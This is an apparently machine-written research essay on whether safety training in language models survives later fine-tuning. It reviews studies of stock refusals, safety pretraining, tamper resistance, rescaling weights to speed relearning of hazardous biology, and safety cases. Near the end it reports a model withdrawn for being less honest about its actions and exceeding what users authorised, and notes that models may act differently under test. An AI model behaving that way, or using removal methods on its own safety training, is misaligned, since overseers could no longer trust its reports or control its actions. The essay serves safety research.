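
The most obvious objection is that a planted circuit may differ from anything a model would learn. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), researchers wrote a circuit into a small transformer by hand, then looked for it in another that they trained from scratch. They caution that the handmade version is no evidence that a trained model would use the same parts. A compiled *b* counter might likewise be much easier or harder for fine-tuning to change than a learned one.

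The tasks are also tiny. Each InterpBench model has only one circuit, whereas a language model has many, and fine-tuning may be able to reuse parts of any of them. A study of single-circuit models would therefore probably overestimate how often fine-tuning has to create new mechanisms. Jain and colleagues' trained models are somewhat better in this respect because they learned five kinds of task.

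Researchers disagree about how much a failure on such models would prove. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues argue that a method which can't find the right circuit in their small models won't give faithful results in the largest ones. Lindner and colleagues also regard success on compiled models as a minimum bar, but note that some methods might rely on features that only real models have. I find the second view more convincing for forecasts, given the problem with small gradients. Failure on all three kinds of model would be good evidence against a method, but failure on one kind could result from how researchers built those models.

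There is direct evidence that the construction method matters. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) is a study of model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a particular behaviour. The researchers used seven training methods to make versions of two small language models, each with one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They made sure that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They also trained new models on these models' outputs.

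They then tried to identify the quirks from the models' internals. One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models, but only 16.3% of the time in those trained on another model's outputs. Which training method made quirks easiest to find also depended on the quirk and the base model.

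This experiment planted behaviours rather than circuits, and it tested methods for interpreting finished models, not for forecasting. But probes and steering vectors also depend on how a model represents things, so forecasts that use them could easily have the same problem. For example, a probe might predict reuse perfectly in compiled models but fail in trained models with the same behaviour.

Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each method on models built in many different ways. For a study of forecasts, this means reporting a separate score for each construction method and trusting a ranking of forecasters only if it holds across them. Retraining the same models with the data in a different order would probably add much less, because when Szablewski and colleagues tried this for one quirk, the results varied far less than between training methods.

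## Could a forecast support a claim that safety training will last?

Suppose that one forecasting method did hold up across models built in many different ways. A developer could then offer its forecasts as evidence of durability, which is how well a trained behaviour survives later fine-tuning. The argument that safety training will be fragile has four steps:

1. A measurement of the base model predicts that safety training will only add a wrapper.
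2. A wrapper leaves the old mechanism for writing harmful answers intact.
3. An intact mechanism needs little training to come back into use.
4. So later fine-tuning could easily remove the safety training.

The reverse argument starts from a forecast that safety training will replace the old mechanism. Later fine-tuning would then have to rebuild that mechanism, which should take far more training, so the safety training should last. In both arguments, the steps after the forecast are also open to doubt.

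### Losing safety by accident

Later fine-tuning often weakens safety training, even when nobody is trying to remove it. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave three base models safety training with nine kinds of safe answer, then fine-tuned them on 10,000 ordinary instructions. The share of harmful requests that the models answered harmfully rose in all 27 combinations of model and answer type.

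A good safety score right after safety training was a poor predictor of whether a model would stay safe. One Mistral model trained with DPO gave harmful answers to 0.06% of the test requests after safety training, but to 75.4% after further fine-tuning on ordinary instructions.

A claim that safety training will last has to specify the later fine-tuning. Safety training might survive when a customer trains the model on mathematics, which doesn't directly target its refusals, but not when someone who wants harmful answers trains it on examples of them.

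### Does a wrapper make safety fragile?

Step 2 is true by definition, but researchers have shown wrappers most clearly in small synthetic models. The evidence about refusals in larger models is less direct. In earlier work that Zhang and colleagues review, removing a single direction from a model's activations could stop it from refusing. Other studies found that safety training mainly shapes the first few tokens of an answer. These results suggest a thin change but don't establish a wrapper, because an elaborate mechanism could also act through a single direction.

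Step 3 is less secure. Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred demonstrations to recover some of their password-locked capabilities, although all of the capabilities were intact. Ordinary fine-tuning data contains no such demonstrations, so the old behaviour will return only if updates made for another purpose happen to weaken the wrapper. We can't tell from a forecast of "wrapper" which updates would do that.

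The argument therefore works better as a warning about deliberate removal than as a prediction of accidental loss.

### Which mechanism does safety training reuse?

The argument also assumes that the pretrained mechanism is the harmful one. But Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that base models sometimes refuse harmful requests before any safety training. Safety training might then reuse and strengthen an existing mechanism for recognising and declining such requests.

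Safety training can also suppress a mechanism without removing it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues could still steer a finished assistant with their vectors for an evil persona, so whatever those vectors act on had survived assistant training.

Both can happen in the same run, so a forecast of "reuse" alone is ambiguous. A useful forecast would separately predict what happens to the mechanism that supports refusal and to the one that produces harmful answers.

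Even if safety training will strengthen an existing refusal mechanism, the effect may not last. If a small change to the weights can strengthen the mechanism, another small change may weaken it.

### Stock refusals and natural ones

Zhang and colleagues argue that safety training fades partly because of the answers developers train models to give. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information", while the most common opening among its replies to harmless requests appeared in only about 1% of them.

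The researchers call such refusals outlier modes, meaning that the model gives nearly the same answer to very different requests and that the base model would have been unlikely to write that answer. A model learned a fixed refusal within about 100 steps, roughly as fast as it learned to reply to harmful requests with an unrelated fixed sentence. Training may have attached a stock phrase to an existing detector of harmful requests, which would explain this speed, but the researchers did not trace the circuit.

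Their alternative is to train on answers that explain why the particular request is harmful. They measure how natural an answer is by its perplexity under the original model,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · log p₀(r | x)),

where p₀(r | x) is the original model's probability of answer r to request x, and n is the number of tokens in the answer. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B.

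| Safe answers used in training | Harmful answers after safety training | Harmful answers after ordinary fine-tuning | Rise (points) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusals | 41.9% | 79.8% | 38.0 | 38.4 |
| An assistant model's usual answers | 37.7% | 68.7% | 31.0 | 6.5 |
| Natural explanations | 35.1% | 60.6% | 25.5 | 3.6 |
| Stock refusals that interrupt an unsafe answer | 77.4% | 82.0% | 4.6 | 3.6 |

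Natural explanations did best among the first three rows, both before and after the ordinary fine-tuning. When the later training was on school mathematics, the share of harmful requests that the model refused also fell less with natural explanations (from 67.7% to 34.2%) than with stock refusals (from 60.6% to 16.2%).

The rise alone is a poor measure of durability. The model in the last row had the smallest rise because it had hardly any safety to lose. It had the same perplexity as the model trained on natural explanations but ended up far less safe.

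The advantage is also less consistent for retention than for final safety. In Qwen2.5-7B, natural explanations gave the lowest final rate of harmful answers (58.7%), but that rate had risen by 30 points, compared with 26 for stock refusals. Much of the benefit in this model came from starting at a safer level.

### Could a developer measure naturalness beforehand?

Higher perplexity correlated with a larger increase in harmfulness across the training variants in each of the three settings, with coefficients of 0.49 to 0.67. The correlation fell to 0.28 when the researchers pooled the settings. Below a perplexity of about 3, more natural answers did not improve safety proportionally. Zhang and colleagues recommend perplexity only for screening possible safety answers, not as a replacement for safety tests.

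They calculated perplexity on answers that the model wrote after safety training, so the measure is available before a customer's fine-tuning but not before the safety training itself. For an earlier forecast, a developer could calculate the original model's perplexity on the planned training answers, since the definition in the paper's appendix applies to any answer.

Limited evidence suggests that this would work. Before training, the researchers measured the model's loss on four harmful requests paired with different training answers. The loss was 6.74 for a fixed refusal and 1.23 for natural answers. If these are ordinary per-token averages, they correspond to perplexities of about 850 and 3.4. The trained models' own answers had perplexities of 38.4 and 3.6. The order is the same, but the figure for the fixed refusal is much lower, probably in part because the model trained on it often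 didn't refuse.

Four requests are far too few to validate the shortcut. A proper test would calculate perplexity on many sets of planned answers, record a forecast for each, and only then run the safety training and the later fine-tuning. Even accurate forecasts would be about behaviour, because perplexity measures how probable an answer is, not which circuit produces it.

### Does earlier safety training last longer?

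Developers can also introduce safety during pretraining, for example by rewriting unsafe web pages as educational articles or refusals. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a 1.7-billion-parameter model pretrained this way with a standard model of the same size. They then gave both models the same safety training before fine-tuning them on school mathematics.

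They also tried to transfer the advantage through distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's next-token probabilities. All the students started from the standard pretrained model. The attack success rate in the table is the share of harmful requests the model complied with, averaged over four benchmarks.

| Model | Attack success before mathematics training | Attack success after | Average score on general tests |
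|---|---|---|---|
| Safety in pretraining | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.4% |
| Standard pretraining | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.0% |
| Student corrected on its own answers by the safety-pretrained teacher | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.2% |
| Student trained on that teacher's answers | 0.31% | 15.47% | 46.5% |
| Student corrected on its own answers by a teacher with only later safety training | 1.78% | 15.82% | 48.1% |

The first two rows support the view that earlier safety training lasts better. But the safety-pretrained model was also much less capable. It scored 26.6% on MMLU, where guessing would give 25%, so its attack success rate could be low partly because it was unable to give useful harmful answers.

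The student in the third row is better evidence that capable models can have durable safety, since its general score matched the standard model's. It acquired this durability after its own pretraining had finished, so the timing of the safety training can't be the whole cause. The teacher and the method of instruction both mattered, since changing either one removed the benefit.

The students' results also show that a safety score can be a poor guide to whether safety training will last. Attack success was 0.16% for one student and 0.31% for another before the mathematics training, and rose to 5.16% and 15.47% after it.

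In a separate test, Shang and colleagues mixed harmful examples into the mathematics data. Once these examples made up 20% of the data, the distilled student was no longer safer than the standard model, while the safety-pretrained teacher remained substantially safer than both. Shang and colleagues measured the models' answers and word probabilities but not their circuits, although they describe safety pretraining as embedding safety deeply.

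### Gone, or only slow to return?

The reverse argument, that safety training will last if it replaces the model's old mechanism, has a gap in its first step because the fine-tuned model may still contain a mechanism it no longer depends on. For example, some of Jain and colleagues' models could still use the *a* counter when the prompt began with a different symbol.

A developer would therefore need the stronger forecast that safety training will destroy the old mechanism or that the model will never acquire it. Even if that forecast were correct, the model might still relearn the harmful task quickly. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that the amount of information a model retains about a harmful task cannot, on its own, guarantee slow relearning. Recovery also depends on how the weights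 represent the model's function (its parameterisation).

The two-weight network f(x) = a·b·x shows how. Setting both weights to 1 gives the same function as setting a to 10 and b to 0.1, but the kernel at x = 1, which is a² + b², is 2 for the balanced version and about 100 for the unbalanced one. If we train both to raise the output at x = 1 from 1 to 2, with a learning rate of 0.01, the balanced version takes more than 100 steps to get within 0.01 of the target and the unbalanced one takes one step.

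A similar rescaling of attention heads leaves all of a model's answers unchanged. Rosati and colleagues tried this on two public 6.9-billion-parameter models, one of which had hazardous biology filtered out of its pretraining data. They then trained both models on questions about hazardous biology. The table gives accuracy after 293 updates.

| Model | Questions used in training | New questions |
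|---|---|---|
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

As released, the filtered model looks more resistant. Rescaling it removes the difference on the training questions, and rescaling the unfiltered model can reverse the order. The unfiltered model was pretrained on data that included the hazardous material, but after it was rescaled to learn more slowly, it took 225 updates to reach 60% accuracy on the training questions, compared with 150 for the filtered model as released. So slow recovery is not good evidence that a capability is absent, either.

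Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance other researchers reported for the filtered model is just an artefact of parameterisation. Their figures don't quite support this, because the rescaled filtered model was still six points behind the unfiltered model as released on new questions. A fairer comparison would use the fastest version of each model, since rescaling might also speed up the unfiltered one. Rosati and colleagues also ran each version only three times, with standard deviations of roughly 2 to 8 points.

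Their mathematical result is more secure. They construct a model whose final representation contains no information about the right answers, but which recovers in one training step. They do this by setting the last layer's weights to zero and leaving the features below it unchanged. Even a powerful probe of the final representation would find no information about the right answers, although the model still has almost everything it needs to produce them.

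Slow recovery still has some value for an ordinary customer, who will fine-tune the weights as released. When Shang and colleagues trained a filtered model on school mathematics, its accuracy on hazardous biology rose only from 24.6% to 25.2%. The accuracy of a different model, which researchers had trained to forget the material after pretraining, rose from 28.1% to 36.3%. But an attacker can choose the parameterisation, so a claim about deliberate removal has to hold for the one with the fastest recovery that an attacker could reach.

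### Forecasts in a safety case

Developers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because new AI capabilities make it hard to match the rigour of those in other industries.

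The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, so they don't directly address whether safety training would survive a customer's fine-tuning. But a long reinforcement learning run is also a form of later training, and it could weaken earlier safety training. A forecast made before the run could be useful evidence about that risk.

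OpenAI has already used something like a pilot for this purpose. In August 2026 it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered "more evidence of alignment" from smaller-scale training and evaluations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Forecasts from the training data would also fit the guidelines, which call for developers to review their datasets both by hand and with AI agents.

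At this stage, a forecast doesn't have to be very accurate to help. A developer could use it to choose between two sets of safety answers or to decide which mechanisms to examine after training. If it predicts a wrapper, the developer could plan more severe tests of whether fine-tuning removes the safety training. A false alarm would mean some extra testing, but a mistaken forecast of durability could lead the developer to skip a test that would have revealed a problem. In a safety case, a forecast of durability should therefore need much stronger evidence than a forecast of fragility.

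Developers can check the forecast only by testing the finished model. In a recent case, problems with GPT-6.1 Astra appeared in tests after training. OpenAI cancelled its release because it was less honest than its predecessor about its own actions and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI hopes to build later models by running more reinforcement learning on the same base model. A forecast that used only the base model would have been the same for the failed run and the runs OpenAI hopes will succeed.

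To support a claim that safety training will last, developers would need to fine-tune copies of the finished model on the kinds of data that customers use and measure safety after each run. For a model with public weights, they would also need to try to remove the safety training, including from rescaled versions of the model. They can't test every fine-tuning run, so knowing the mechanism could help them argue about the cases they haven't tested. But they could establish the mechanism more reliably by examining the finished model than from a forecast.

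Tests of finished models also have a weakness, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Under the guidelines, developers should track this. A forecast made from the base model and the training data doesn't depend on how the finished model behaves under test, so a large disagreement between the forecast and the test results would be a good reason to investigate.

OpenAI does not currently depend on either kind of evidence alone. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a safety review before a model can move to the next stage of development. During training, the company relies heavily on isolating its models from outside systems, because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm".
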